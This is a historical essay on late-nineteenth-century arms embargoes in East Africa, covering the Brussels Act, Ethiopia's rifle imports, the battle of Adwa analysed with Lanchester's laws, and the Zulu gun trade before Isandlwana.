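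Earlier rifle replacements had the same effect on a smaller scale. *Firearms in the East African Hinterland* (Pawełczak 2025) describes how breech-loaders that European armies had withdrawn reached East Africa from the 1870s, although muzzle-loaders still dominated the market. In the 1840s a musket that had passed inspection at the Tower of London cost 3.25 to 4.25 thalers on the coast. In the 1880s a Winchester repeater, presumably used, could cost as little as 2 to 2.5 thalers, about a quarter of what Menelik paid Rimbaud for an old musket. Zanzibar, the region's main port, imported about 23,000 guns in 1859–60 and between 80,000 and 100,000 in 1888. Many were bad, and some reportedly fell apart after four or five shots. In the 1890s a Spanish factory was making cheap copies of the Winchester.

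The factories also needed foreign customers. In *Rulers, guns, and money*, Grant (2007) argues that by the late nineteenth century arms makers could no longer survive on orders from their own governments. In his account, they pursued their own profits and persuaded their governments that arms sales brought prestige and influence abroad, whereas historians had usually treated the firms as agents of their countries. The sales often worked against diplomacy, because they could give a state without factories the means to resist conquest. One of his examples is Ethiopia, which bought weapons from Italy before the Italians invaded.

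The Italian sales support this argument less than they seem to. Antonelli was an envoy as well as a salesman, and Rome wanted Menelik armed. Italian officials misjudged Menelik, but they had not lost control of any firm. Belgium is a better example. Its king invited the powers to Brussels, where they signed the ban, and three years later gunmakers in Liège were selling rifles to Terzian.

Governments had put trade ahead of arms control before. In 1862 the Portuguese governor of Angola told a British official that the best way to reduce slave sales on the lower Congo was to ban the powder and guns that British merchants brought there. The official rejected the idea, partly because a ban might hurt British commerce.

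### What the Brussels Act banned

The declared purpose of the Brussels Act was to suppress the slave trade, and the Act treated firearms as one of the trade's causes. This concern had some basis, since rifles helped Menelik's own army take captives. But the powers had other reasons too. In 1888 people on the coast of what is now Tanzania rose against German rule, and Germany and Britain blockaded the coast together. *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm 2021) traces the ban to these events and concludes that it served the joint interests of the empires dividing up the continent. *Zoning Control* (2022) similarly describes the Act as being, for colonial governments, the counterpart and successor to the Berlin Act of 1885.

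The *General Act*, in the official American text on govinfo, sets out the rules on firearms in Articles VIII to XIV. The ban applied between 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, and to islands within 100 nautical miles of the shore. This zone included Ethiopia and every port that served it, but not Egypt or most of South Africa.

Within the zone, Article VIII prohibited the import of firearms, "especially of rifles and improved weapons", together with powder, bullets and cartridges. Article IX allowed some exceptions, but importers had to deposit all guns in a public warehouse, and the authorities could not release rifles, breech-loaders, magazine guns, cartridges or percussion caps for general sale. A merchant could take out only smoothbore flintlocks and coarse "trade powder", and could not sell even these where the slave trade was active. These terms would have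 barred Rimbaud's forty-year-old percussion muskets from general sale. They made little difference to merchants around the mouth of the Congo, whose customers had long preferred flintlocks because they needed no imported caps.

Colonial governments could still arm their own forces. A private person could have a modern gun for self-defence if he gave guarantees that he would not pass it on. Officials then stamped the weapon and issued a five-year permit, which they could revoke if he misused it.

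The Act left each government to police its own ports and created no inspectors to check another power's. Article XI required the signatories to exchange information on the arms traffic, and Article XII committed them to adopt penalties, or at least to propose them to their parliaments. The Act prohibited arms imports into Africa but did not limit what a factory in Liège could make or sell, although Article XII did call for punishing accomplices. The rules ran for twelve years and then renewed automatically for two years at a time.

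The Act also did little to stop guns at sea. Its articles on searching ships concerned the slave trade and allowed searches only of vessels under 500 tons. The French mail steamers that carried some of Terzian's rifles down the Red Sea were far larger. France had long refused to let foreign warships search vessels under its flag, and it excluded the articles on searches when it ratified the Act.

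### Ethiopia's legal position

A treaty that Yohannes made with Britain and Egypt on 3 June 1884, reproduced by Documents de droit international, gave Ethiopia a clear right to import weapons. It allowed all goods, "including arms and ammunition", to pass freely through Massawa under British protection. Eight months later Italian troops landed at Massawa, and the Treaty of Wuchale then set new rules for the port. In Horn Affairs' *Text of Wuchale Treaty* (2011), Article 5 sets a customs duty of 8 per cent on caravans and Article 6 deals separately with arms, so this route now depended on Italy's goodwill.

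Ethiopia was not one of the seventeen signatories of the Brussels Act, and the evidence that it joined through Italy, as some histories say, is weak. That evidence comes largely from Baron Blanc, the Italian foreign minister, who had good reason to exaggerate because by the spring of 1895 he was asking the signatories to stop all weapons from reaching Menelik. In a dispatch that the Italian ambassador forwarded to the American secretary of state (*Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham*), Blanc claimed that Menelik had asked to be admitted to the conference, had let Italy represent him and had approved its decisions in advance.

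Blanc cited dated treaties or declarations for several Somali and Afar rulers, but for Menelik he quoted only part of an undated letter to Crispi. In it Menelik asked the Italian ambassador in Brussels to discuss "in my name" any questions concerning his state, and said he did not object to reforms that the Christian powers might adopt. He then asked Crispi to ensure that his state was not deprived of "the necessary arms and ammunition". The letter authorised Italy to speak for Menelik, but it can hardly count as consent to an arms embargo on his own state.

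Menelik's status mattered because, under Article X, a power that held the coast could not normally refuse passage to weapons bound for an inland territory under another "signatory or adherent power". The inland government had to certify that the guns were for its own authorities and not for sale. If Ethiopia had joined the Act as an independent state, Menelik could sign the certificate himself and France had to let his rifles through. If Ethiopia was an Italian protectorate, only Italy could certify them. If it was neither, the general ban applied even though Ethiopia had never agreed to it.

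Italy held the second view, which depended on the disputed Article 17 of Wuchale. *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* points out that the claim was also weak because the Berlin Act's rule on new protectorates covered only the African coast, and Ethiopia had no coastline.

Britain went along with Italy for as long as it could. Hansard, the record of debates in the British parliament, records that on 13 March 1896, less than two weeks after Adwa, a member asked whether the treaty of 1884 was still in force. George Curzon, speaking for the Foreign Office, replied that nobody had abrogated it, but that Wuchale had made some of its provisions inoperative and that the Brussels Act affected its clause on arms. On this view, Ethiopia had lost a right granted by Britain because of two other treaties, one that Menelik had renounced and one that he had not signed. The following year Britain made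 a new treaty with him, printed in The Hongkong Government Gazette in April 1898, which let weapons for the emperor cross British territory under the conditions of the Brussels Act.

### Three powers on one coast

In the early 1890s Italy could close Massawa and Assab. Britain held Zeila, Berbera and, across the gulf, Aden, and let only small lots of arms through to Harar. France held Obock and Djibouti and did not want to close them. An embargo would have helped Italy, a rival, to conquer the country inland from those ports. According to Çakar, France kept selling because it feared that Italy, once it had taken Ethiopia, could go on to threaten French possessions in central Africa.

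Çakar argues that after 1890 the colonial powers preferred to work through private traders because a government could then arm a friend without being held responsible. Terzian's deals involved an Ottoman subject, Belgian guns and a French port, so if Italy complained, each government could blame another.

Smaller cargoes moved by dhow, a sailing vessel used in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. The Brussels Act set strict rules for dhows that flew a European flag. The owner had to be a subject of that power or under its protection, own land in the district or post a bond, have no conviction for slave trading, and renew his papers every year. But the power whose flag he flew decided whether he met these conditions, and a dhow with French papers could sail past a British or Italian patrol.

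Blanc's appeal also went to Berlin. On 27 May 1895 the Swiss envoy there, Roth, reported in *Le Ministre de Suisse à Berlin* what a senior German official had told him in confidence. The official said the Germans blamed the smuggling on France and Britain and saw no sign that any of the guns came from Germany. They were nevertheless looking into whether they could legally forbid arms exports to Ethiopia, mainly so that Italy could cite their example when it asked France and Britain to do the same. The only other remedy they saw was an Italian blockade of the whole coast, which they considered out of the question. It would have meant stopping ships bound for a French colony. Italy seized the *Doelwijk* only after it had lost the war.

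### Places where controls worked better

The sultan of Zanzibar limited the sale of gunpowder on the mainland, with some success. Pawełczak thinks this helps explain why a few peoples in the hinterland, the area within about 400 kilometres of the coast, never took up firearms. They perfected forms of warfare modelled on the Maasai and the Ngoni, who trained their young men to fight in age groups. But Pawełczak gives more weight to these peoples' small part in the caravan trade. Those with ivory to sell, or caravans to rob, usually got guns. Powder and muskets also came from Portuguese territory to the south, and until the early 1880s smugglers brought weapons from the Arabian coast.

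Macola (2010), in *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa*, finds that gun-running from Angola into what is now north-western Zambia continued for years under British rule, and that officials brought gun ownership and sales under full control only in the early 1920s. The guns were mostly muzzle-loaders. Local smiths could repair them, people made their own flints, and almost any home-made shot would do, so a ban on new muskets took a long time to have much effect. Menelik's breech-loaders needed imported cartridges, so a ban that actually closed the coast could have hurt him sooner.

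Britain, France and Italy finally cooperated on 13 December 1906, when they signed an agreement on arms for Ethiopia. The French government published it, and *Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*, sent from Paris, includes a translation. Each power promised to supervise its own ports rigorously and to grant transit permits only when the Ethiopian government requested them, named the recipients, gave the type and quantity of weapons, and certified that the weapons were not for sale. France kept its position on searches on the high seas, but agreed that British and Italian officials could check French-flagged dhows in their own waters. The three governments would exchange lists of licensed dhows every year and require owners to paint marks on their boats that patrols could recognise at a distance.

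By then France had reasons to agree. It had settled its main colonial quarrels with Britain in 1904, and Italy was no longer trying to conquer Ethiopia. In a companion treaty, the three powers declared a common interest in keeping Ethiopia intact (Office of the Historian, 1906). They also wanted to prevent disturbances in their own colonies. Britain had been fighting a Somali religious leader, Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, for years, and rifles landed on this coast could reach his followers. Menelik thanked the powers for promising to maintain his independence, but made it a condition that the arrangement not limit his sovereign rights (Hansard, 1906).

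The agreement also fell far short of what Blanc had asked for. It targeted private dealers and smugglers, while the emperor could still import weapons for his own use. Çakar writes that it disrupted most of the arms trade in the region, and that Terzian turned to other business for the rest of his life. One dealer's career, without import figures, is weak evidence of a wider disruption, and Terzian may have had other reasons to leave the trade. Some smuggling certainly continued. The British records in Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 3 'Arms traffic'* cover a blockade of part of the Somali coast in 1908, a new regulation on arms at sea in 1910 and patrols from Aden in 1911.

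### What an effective embargo needed

An embargo is easier to enforce if there are few suppliers, if the governments involved all want it to work, and if they control the route. The cases met these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Few suppliers? | Shared interest? | Control of the route? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1890–96 | No | No, France wanted a check on Italy | No, Djibouti stayed open | Modern rifles kept arriving |
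| East African hinterland, before 1888 | No | Partial | Partial, with leaks from Arabia and Portuguese territory | Guns spread widely, but some peoples did without |
| North-western Zambia, until the early 1920s | No | Uncertain | No, traders came overland from Angola | Gun-running continued under colonial rule |
| Ethiopia, after 1906 | No | Yes, against private trade | Mostly | Private trade probably fell, while the government could still import |

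In Ethiopia, the powers' shared interest in controlling the arms trade made the biggest difference. Europe had no fewer gunmakers in 1906 than in 1893, and the same three powers still divided the coast. But by 1906 France wanted the trade controlled, which closed the gap in enforcement at Djibouti and on the dhows. Controlling the route was also essential, but no power could do it alone without a blockade that risked war with the others.

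These cases don't show what happens when only a few factories in the world can make the weapon, which is much closer to the situation with the most advanced AI chips. A single power that controlled every source of rifles might have cut off Menelik's supply without holding any ports, but it would have had to act before he built up his stock of cartridges.

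## How the battle of Adwa was won, and how much the rifles contributed

By the spring of 1895, when Italy asked the other powers to stop arms from reaching Menelik, he probably had most of the rifles his army would carry to Adwa. His men first used these rifles on a large scale against Italian forces that December at Amba Alagi, in a battle he had not meant to fight.

### From Amba Alagi to Adwa

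Menelik wanted to defeat the main Italian army first and deal with small detachments later. According to McLachlan's *Armies of the Adowa Campaign 1896*, the vanguard was supposed to march past Major Toselli's position, because his 1,800 men could not threaten its rear. Two commanders, Gebeyehu and Tafese, attacked anyway, and the fighting drew in about 30,000 men. The Ethiopians won but may have suffered 3,000 casualties. Menelik forgave both men.

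The next Italian post, the fort at Mekelle, was too strong to bypass. It held about 1,200 men, most of them askari. The Ethiopian guns had a longer range than the Italian ones, about 4,500 metres against 3,800, but every infantry assault failed. The defenders had laid barbed wire, sharpened stakes and broken bottles, and most of the attackers were barefoot. After about two weeks the Ethiopians cut off the fort's water, and on 20 January 1896 the garrison surrendered.

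Menelik let the garrison leave with its weapons, lent it 500 mules and sent Makonnen to escort it to the Italian lines. *The Battle of Adwa* (Milkias and Metaferia, 2005) presents this as generosity. McLachlan stresses that the escort let Makonnen take a large force deep into Italian-held country without a fight. Menelik probably acted for both reasons.

Menelik reached Adwa on 14 February. Baratieri had dug in at Sauria, 26 kilometres to the east, where almost impassable ground protected his flanks. For two weeks neither side attacked, and both ran low on food. Menelik had placed food depots along his routes north, but his army had stripped the country around Adwa of food and cut down most of its trees for firewood. If the army went hungry for long, the lords and their men would start to go home. On the Italian side, two Tigrayan lords who had served Italy, Sebhat and Hagos, had changed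 sides with about 2,000 men whom the Italians had armed. They cut the telegraph and disrupted Baratieri's supply line on the road to Asmara. By the end of the month he had food for only a few more days.

On 25 February Crispi telegraphed that the campaign was a "military phthisis" (a wasting disease), not a war. Baratieri suggested a withdrawal to his four brigade commanders, but they all wanted to attack. One of them, General Vittorio Dabormida, said that Italy would rather lose two or three thousand men than retreat in dishonour. Spies reported that much of Menelik's army was away foraging or in church, which was an exaggeration. On 29 February Baratieri ordered an advance that night. Menelik had just announced that his army would leave the next day, march around the Italians and enter Eritrea. If Baratieri had waited one more day, there would probably have been no battle at Adwa.

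### The night march

Baratieri planned to occupy a chain of mountains about 11 kilometres east of Adwa before dawn and challenge Menelik to attack him there, rather than storm Menelik's camp. His brigades could then have covered the gaps between the mountains and sent each other reserves behind the mountains. McLachlan considers this a strong position, since the Ethiopians would have had to charge straight at the Italians over ground that favoured the defender.

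The army set out at nine in the evening along narrow footpaths. General Matteo Albertone's askari marched on the left, General Giuseppe Arimondi's brigade in the centre and Dabormida's on the right, with General Giuseppe Ellena's reserve behind. Albertone's men strayed onto Arimondi's path and held him up for about an hour.

Albertone then reached the hill that Baratieri meant him to occupy. Baratieri's map called it Kidane Meret, but the hill had no name. Local people used that name for a place about six kilometres further on, and Albertone's guides told him he had not yet arrived. He waited for Arimondi to appear on his right, and when nobody came he followed the guides. At dawn his brigade of about 4,000 men stood alone in front of Menelik's army.

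Milkias and Metaferia blame the mistake on deliberate misinformation from Ethiopian peasants. Some of Baratieri's scouts did work for Menelik, but the map is enough to explain it, because an honest guide would have pointed to the same place.

### Three separate defeats

Ras Alula, who had won at Dogali in 1887, had scouts across the area, and they saw Albertone's troops moving into position. The fighting began at about six. The first soldiers to fight on both sides were Africans, since Albertone's men were all African except for perhaps a hundred Europeans, according to Harvard's *The Battle of Adwa*, a review of Raymond Jonas's history of the battle.

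Albertone's leading battalion had pushed too far ahead, and the Ethiopians drove it back in panic. His main body held for some time, and its artillery did great damage. Gebeyehu, who had started the battle at Amba Alagi, died leading a frontal charge. By some accounts Menelik considered retreating, until Empress Taytu and Ras Mengesha persuaded him to send in his reserve of 25,000 men. The Ethiopians also brought up quick-firing guns, which silenced the Italian batteries. The brigade had lost both flanks when it broke around half past ten, and the Ethiopians captured Albertone.

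Baratieri had heard firing early on but took it for a skirmish. At 6.45 he sent Dabormida forward to support Albertone from the Spur of Belah, a ridge that covered the Italian centre. Dabormida found Albertone was much further off and kept going. He followed the ground to the right, into a valley about five kilometres north of Albertone. He then reported that he was "holding out his hand to Albertone", and Baratieri assumed the two brigades were about to join. Three messengers set out to correct the mistake, but none reached Dabormida. Nobody used the army's heliographs, which signal with mirrors.

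Dabormida had left only a few local troops on the Spur, and the Ethiopians soon drove them off. Meanwhile, Albertone's fugitives ran towards Arimondi's brigade with the Ethiopians close behind, so Arimondi's men could not fire freely without hitting their own side. Other Ethiopians poured over the Spur and into the gap between the brigades. Two companies of Bersaglieri, the Italian light infantry, tried to retake the Spur and were wiped out. An askari battalion on the other flank fled. Baratieri ordered a general retreat, and by noon the centre and the reserve had collapsed.

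Dabormida knew nothing of this. His men had beaten off several attacks, and at noon he ordered an advance. By two o'clock the rest of the Italian army was beaten, and about 40,000 Ethiopians were turning on his brigade. Milkias and Metaferia write that twelve of the brigade's fourteen officers in one part of the field fell within twelve minutes. The soldiers had marched all night and were short of water and ammunition. Dabormida sounded the retreat at perhaps half past four and died soon afterwards.

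| Brigade | Rifles, McLachlan's count | Rifles, another published count | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertone (left) | 4,076 | 4,339 | Broke at about 10.30; general captured |
| Arimondi (centre) | 2,493 | 3,324 | Broke at about noon; general killed |
| Dabormida (right) | 3,800 | 4,833 | Retreated at about 4.30; general killed |
| Ellena (reserve) | 4,150 | 3,032 | Collapsed with the centre; general wounded |
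| Total | 14,519 | 15,528 | |

The times are approximate, and other accounts put Albertone's collapse up to two hours earlier.

Few Italian units retreated in good order. Oromo cavalry rode close enough to fire pistols into the retreating crowd. The Ethiopian army pursued the main column for about 14 kilometres, then lit beacons on the hilltops to call out the country people, who killed many stragglers.

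### How many fought and died

Estimates of the size of Menelik's army range from 73,000 to 120,000 men. McLachlan thinks it probably had at least 100,000, about 80,000 of them with rifles. Milkias and Metaferia put it at 90,000, including 20,000 without guns.

McLachlan takes the figure of 80,000 from an Italian lieutenant named Melli and a Russian named Elets, both of whom he describes as observers. But according to AfTeR's *The Emperor Menelik and His War against Italy*, a catalogue entry on Elets's 1898 book, Elets relied mainly on the papers of Nikolai Leontiev, the adventurer whom some accounts credit with the Russian rifles, so the figure is less independent than it looks. Menelik could not have known his exact strength, since each lord brought his own followers. Estimates of the Italian force range from 14,519 to 17,770, partly because some leave out men in support roles.

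McLachlan puts the Italian side's dead at 6,133, including about 2,000 askari and 954 men who were never found. Another 1,428 escaped wounded, and the Ethiopians took between 3,000 and 4,000 prisoners. Caulk, in his later work, counts about 5,900 dead but only 1,000 askari among them. Estimates of Ethiopian losses differ more, from 3,886 killed and 6,000 wounded in contemporary figures to 7,000 killed and 10,000 wounded. By either estimate, the Ethiopians probably had more men killed and wounded combined than the Italian side.

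The Ethiopians treated most Italian prisoners fairly well, but they regarded captured askari from Tigray as traitors. They cut off the right hand and left foot of hundreds of these men, many of whom died. McLachlan estimates that about 800 were mutilated, while Milkias and Metaferia give the number as 406. In their account, Ras Mengesha demanded the punishment, the head of the Ethiopian Church passed the sentence and Menelik let it stand.

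### A worked example with Lanchester's laws

Numbers clearly mattered at Adwa. Two simple models that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 help to show how good the Italians would have had to be to make up for being outnumbered. Let E and I be the numbers of Ethiopians and Italians still fighting, E₀ and I₀ the numbers at the start, and e and i the rates at which one Ethiopian and one Italian put opponents out of action.

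Lanchester's linear law describes a series of duels, such as a sword fight in a narrow pass. Only equal numbers can engage at once, so the men waiting behind do not affect the rate of killing. If m pairs are fighting, the Ethiopians lose i × m men a minute and the Italians lose e × m. The two armies are evenly matched when

e × E₀ = i × I₀

An army twice as large is twice as strong.

The square law describes aimed fire on open ground, where every man can shoot at any opponent. The Ethiopians now lose i × I men a minute and the Italians lose e × E. A larger army does more shooting, and each of its men is also less likely to be hit. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives

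e × (E₀² − E²) = i × (I₀² − I²)

The armies are evenly matched when both would reach zero at the same time, which means that e × E₀² = i × I₀². An army twice as large is therefore four times as strong.

One published order of battle lists 80,000 Ethiopian rifles and 42 guns against 15,528 Italian rifles and 56 guns, a ratio of about 5.2 to 1 in rifles. To match the Ethiopians, each Italian soldier would have had to be about 5 times as effective as an Ethiopian under the linear law, and about 27 times under the square law. With McLachlan's lower Italian total, these figures rise to 5.5 and 30.

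The casualties allow a rough check on how effective the Italians were. They had about 7,600 men killed or wounded, not counting wounded prisoners, and they killed or wounded between 9,900 and 17,000 Ethiopians. Under the linear law, this makes an Italian soldier 1.3 to 2.2 times as effective as an Ethiopian one. Under the square law, the figure is about 8 to 14. Both estimates are well short of what the Italians needed to offset the Ethiopians' greater numbers, but they probably understate how well the Italians fought before they broke, since many died while fleeing.

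The model fits Adwa badly in several ways. It assumes one battle between two whole armies, but the Italian brigades fought separately, and under the square law dividing an army greatly weakens it. If the whole Ethiopian army had met the four brigades one after another, the brigades would have been equivalent to a single force of only about 7,900 men. (The squares of the four brigades' sizes add up to about 62 million, against 241 million for the square of their total.) On this calculation, the Italians lost about three-quarters of their fighting strength by separating.

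The terrain partly offset the advantage of numbers. Ridges, thorn bushes and tall grass hid men from each other, so most of the 80,000 could not have fired at the same target, and the fighting was often closer to the linear law. The Ethiopians also usually finished an attack by rushing in with swords and spears. Neither equation includes panic, but a battalion that runs away stops shooting long before it has lost all its men, and at Adwa the fleeing soldiers also blocked the fire of the troops behind them.

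### The rifles on each side

The most advanced infantry rifle in 1896 was still a smokeless repeater. Italy had one, the Carcano of 1891, but few if any Italian soldiers carried it at Adwa. McLachlan's book states in one place that the rifle had already reached Eritrea, but in another that the troops there received it only in the summer of 1896. Italy held it back because the army had little of the new ammunition and a large stock of the old, and the government did not want to pay for more of the new. Officials even took Carcanos away from some reinforcements before they left Italy.

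Most of Baratieri's Italian troops therefore had the Vetterli-Vitali, a black-powder repeater with a four-round magazine. Some had single-shot Remingtons, including old ones from the army of the Papal States, which Italy had absorbed in 1870. The Remingtons were awkward for men who had trained on repeaters, and some had deteriorated in storage. Italy had sold most of the papal Remingtons to Menelik in the 1880s, so men on both sides may have carried rifles from the same armoury.

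Most Ethiopian riflemen had single-shot breech-loaders such as the Remington, the Gras and the Martini-Henry, and a few had the French Lebel. The Italians' Vetterli-Vitali could fire a short burst faster, but its range was about the same. The fielded gap, the difference between the weapons that two opponents use against each other, was thus much smaller than Ethiopia's distance from the technological frontier.

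The Ethiopians also used their rifles well. Augustus Wylde, an English traveller who visited soon after the battle, thought they shot accurately out to 400 to 600 yards and were as good at short range as any men in Africa. They rarely wasted cartridges because they had paid for most of them themselves. They advanced in loose groups from cover to cover, while the Italians stood shoulder to shoulder. Arimondi had taught his men to spread out, but many newly arrived officers kept to parade-ground formations. From cover, the Ethiopians could pick off officers and gun crews before the final rush.

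The Carcano would probably not have saved Baratieri. Its flatter trajectory would have helped, and its lighter cartridges would have let Dabormida's men carry more ammunition. But it fired at about the same rate as the Vetterli-Vitali, and much of the fighting took place at close range. To reach parity, the Italians would have had to be roughly two to four times as effective as their casualties suggest they were. A better rifle alone was unlikely to achieve that, especially in the hands of men new to the country.

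The Ethiopian artillery contributed less than the rifles. Shells were scarce, the crews had little practice, and Italian witnesses thought most of the guns performed poorly. The exceptions were the quick-firing guns, including perhaps six 37-millimetre Hotchkisses, which were more accurate at long range than the Italian mountain guns. The Italian gunners had to aim again after every shot because the recoil threw the whole carriage back.

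### Unity, food and information

Menelik's advantage in numbers depended on the loyalty of the great lords. The Italians had written to nearly all of them to try to divide them, and some showed Menelik the letters. Makonnen, Ras Mikael of Wollo and King Tekle Haymanot of Gojjam wrote to Baratieri promising to change sides once the battle began. According to Menelik's biographer Afework, cited by Milkias and Metaferia, Menelik knew about these promises and used them to mislead the Italians. McLachlan argues that Menelik had also given the northern lords a reason to stay loyal by never demanding the yearly tribute they owed him. Baratieri expected Menelik to raise at most 60,000 men.

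Menelik also had to feed these men for months. Some of them walked for 150 days to reach the battlefield, along routes that workmen had cleared of trees and stones. Without the supply depots, the army would probably have broken up before the end of February, and Baratieri could have won by staying where he was. During the battle, at least 10,000 women under Taytu carried water to the fighters, while the Italians went thirsty all day.

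The Ethiopians knew much more about the Italians than the Italians knew about them. Many of the Ethiopian men and women who came and went in the Italian camp selling food were spies. The Italians had no reliable maps, and one officer complained that his army depended on informants who were probably in Menelik's pay.

Many of Baratieri's Italian soldiers were recent conscripts in improvised battalions. Some gave the number of their old unit in Italy when asked which unit they belonged to, and some officers learned which troops they would command only at the last moment. The soldiers' boots fell apart on the rocks. The askari were better trained and more experienced, but the map error had put most of them in the worst position on the field.

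The separation of the brigades was probably the main reason a likely Italian defeat became a disaster. If the army had stayed together on the heights, it might still have run out of food and had to retreat, but Menelik would have lost far more men destroying it.

### Could an army with spears and muskets have won?

Italy's earlier battles provide some evidence. The table uses McLachlan's figures, except for the range of Ethiopian losses at Adwa. Most of the figures for the losses of Italy's opponents are rough Italian estimates.

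| Battle | Italy's opponents and their weapons | Odds against Italy | Opponents' killed and wounded | Italian side's killed and wounded | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogali, 1887 | 10,000 Ethiopians, mixed weapons | 18 to 1 | 1,000 (doubtful) | 512 | Ethiopia |
| Agordat, 1893 | 12,000 Sudanese Mahdists, poorly armed | 5.5 to 1 | 2,000 | 232 | Italy |
| Coatit, 1895 | 19,000 Tigrayans, about a third with only swords and spears, and many muzzle-loaders | 5 to 1 | 4,500 | 324 | Italy |
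| Amba Alagi, 1895 | 30,000 Ethiopians, many with breech-loaders | 17 to 1 | 3,000 | 1,800 | Ethiopia |
| Adwa, 1896 | About 100,000 Ethiopians, mostly with breech-loaders | 6 or 7 to 1 | 9,900–17,000 | 7,600, plus prisoners | Ethiopia |

Agordat and Coatit are the most useful comparisons, because the Italian side was outnumbered by nearly the same ratio as at Adwa. In both battles a small Italian-led force, mostly askari, beat an army that attacked with inferior weapons, and killed or wounded about nine men or more for each one it lost. At Adwa it killed or wounded at most about two for each one lost. The Ethiopians' better rifles probably explain much of the difference, but not all of it, since the Italians at Agordat and Coatit fought together, under officers who knew the country, against opponents who were less well led and organised than Menelik's army.

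Dogali and Amba Alagi suggest that a poorly armed army could still have destroyed an isolated force with a large enough advantage in numbers. Menelik's men eventually outnumbered Albertone's by about ten to one. With spears and muskets they might have overrun his brigade, but thousands more of them would probably have died, and they would still have had to fight Arimondi's and Dabormida's brigades. Menelik reportedly wavered over his losses even though his men had modern rifles.

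With spears and muskets instead of modern rifles, Menelik's army would probably have lost to a united Italian force. It might have won part of the battle against the divided force that Baratieri brought, but it probably could not have broken four brigades in one day. The army might also never have assembled, because lords who doubted that Menelik could beat Italy would have had more reason to accept Italian offers. The rifles were probably necessary for a victory on this scale, but not sufficient.

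### Why Menelik stopped, and what he gained

Alula wanted to go on, and later complained that if Menelik had given him the cavalry, "I would have driven the Italians into the sea." Four days after the battle Menelik did start towards Asmara, but Major Salsa, an Italian envoy, met him on the way with an offer of peace. Menelik agreed not to cross the Mereb river into Eritrea if Italy removed its garrison from Adigrat.

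McLachlan lists several reasons why Menelik stopped without invading Eritrea. The two most convincing are military. Eritrea was suffering from famine and lay beyond the last of Menelik's food depots, and his army had already been close to leaving Adwa for lack of supplies. Italy also still had 16,700 men in fortified positions there. It landed about 39,600 officers and men between 25 December and 10 March, most of them too late to join Baratieri. An invasion might also have led the Italian public to support a much larger war. The historian Carlo Conti Rossini argued that two more weeks of fighting would have defeated the Ethiopians, but that seems too confident given the state of the Italian army.

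Menelik also had political reasons. He wanted to secure land in the south and west before other powers took it, and reconquering the north might have strengthened Mengesha, his former rival. McLachlan adds that Menelik feared looking like an aggressor if he entered land he had ceded in the Treaty of Wuchale. That fear can't have weighed very heavily, because the day before the battle he was planning to march into that same land.

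Crispi resigned on 9 March, but Italy and Ethiopia did not make peace until the autumn. Italy first offered to cancel the Treaty of Wuchale if Menelik promised never to accept another power's protectorate. He refused, because the promise would still have let Italy limit his foreign policy. In August the Italians dropped the condition.

The Treaty of Addis Ababa, signed on 26 October 1896, annulled the Treaty of Wuchale. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence "absolutely and without reserve". The two sides wrote the treaty in Amharic and French, so there was no Italian version to dispute. Italy got its prisoners back and agreed to pay 10 million lire for their upkeep. It also kept Eritrea, so Ethiopia still had no port of its own. France and Britain signed treaties with Menelik as an equal in 1897, and he settled the border with Eritrea in further agreements up to 1908. Italy did not invade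 again until 1935.

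## Isandlwana: a Zulu victory without modern rifles

On 22 January 1879, seventeen years before Adwa, a Zulu army destroyed a British camp at Isandlwana, in what is now eastern South Africa. It killed over 1,300 of the roughly 1,800 men there. The British infantry had the Martini-Henry, one of the best rifles of its day, while the Zulu fought mainly with stabbing spears. Their victory is therefore useful for judging how much Menelik's rifles mattered at Adwa.

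### The Zulu army

The Zulu kingdom bordered the British colony of Natal. Sir Bartle Frere, the British High Commissioner for South Africa, saw the Zulu army as the main obstacle to his plan to confederate the region's territories. On 11 December 1878 Britain gave King Cetshwayo an ultimatum that he could not accept without destroying the basis of his power. The ultimatum expired a month later, and the British invaded.

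Cetshwayo's army was a militia, as Laband (1998) explains in *Zulu Strategic and Tactical Options in the Face of the British Invasion*. Boys between fourteen and eighteen gathered at royal homesteads and served as cadets for two or three years. The king then formed cadets of about the same age into a regiment, or *ibutho* (plural *amabutho*). A new regiment served for seven or eight months, and after that for a few months a year. Its men tended the king's cattle, collected tribute and acted as police. They could not marry until the king allowed it, usually when they were about thirty-five.

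The Zulu army had about 40,000 men on paper, but Laband thinks about 29,000 actually mobilised. Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had 17,929 men, of whom 5,476 were British regulars. He split his force into three main columns that were to converge on the Zulu capital, Ulundi.

Cetshwayo knew the columns' strength from his spies, and his white advisers had told him that Britain could always send more men. He failed to find allies among the neighbouring African rulers. He planned to win quickly near the border, threaten Natal without entering it, and negotiate before British reinforcements arrived. He sent his main army against the Centre Column, which Chelmsford accompanied.

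### Twenty thousand guns, mostly old

Laband estimates that the Zulu kingdom held about 20,000 guns by 1879. Several thousand were modern rifles, but the great majority were obsolete muzzle-loaders. Some popular accounts, including World History Encyclopedia's *Anglo-Zulu War*, wrongly describe the Zulu as armed only with spears.

Most of the guns came through Durban, the port of Natal, or through Delagoa Bay in Portuguese Mozambique. Natal's ban on the trade did little to stop it. *Guns to the Zulu Beningfield and Sons of Durban* (Anglo Zulu War Historical Society, 2023) names the Beningfield firm as the main supplier and describes a busy market on the beach at Delagoa Bay. Zulu buyers came there in groups, sometimes of hundreds, to exchange furs, hides and ivory for guns, percussion caps, spare parts and ammunition. Many Zulu held John Dunn responsible for arming the kingdom. Dunn was a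 white hunter and trader whom Cetshwayo had rewarded with a large chiefdom. He used agents, so he and the Durban merchants may often have handled the same guns.

The guns were of poor quality. *A Note on Firearms in the Zulu Kingdom* (Guy, 1971) cites a dispatch of April 1878 in which the governor of Natal described the cheap guns as mainly old Tower muskets. He also mentioned rifles that European governments had condemned, most of which dealers had bought in Prussia for seven shillings and sixpence each. That was a little over nine francs, close to what Rimbaud's muskets cost in Europe. The powder was weak too. One exporter told the British government that its "African trade" powder contained less than 70 per cent saltpetre and was very different from military powder, which usually had about 75 per cent.

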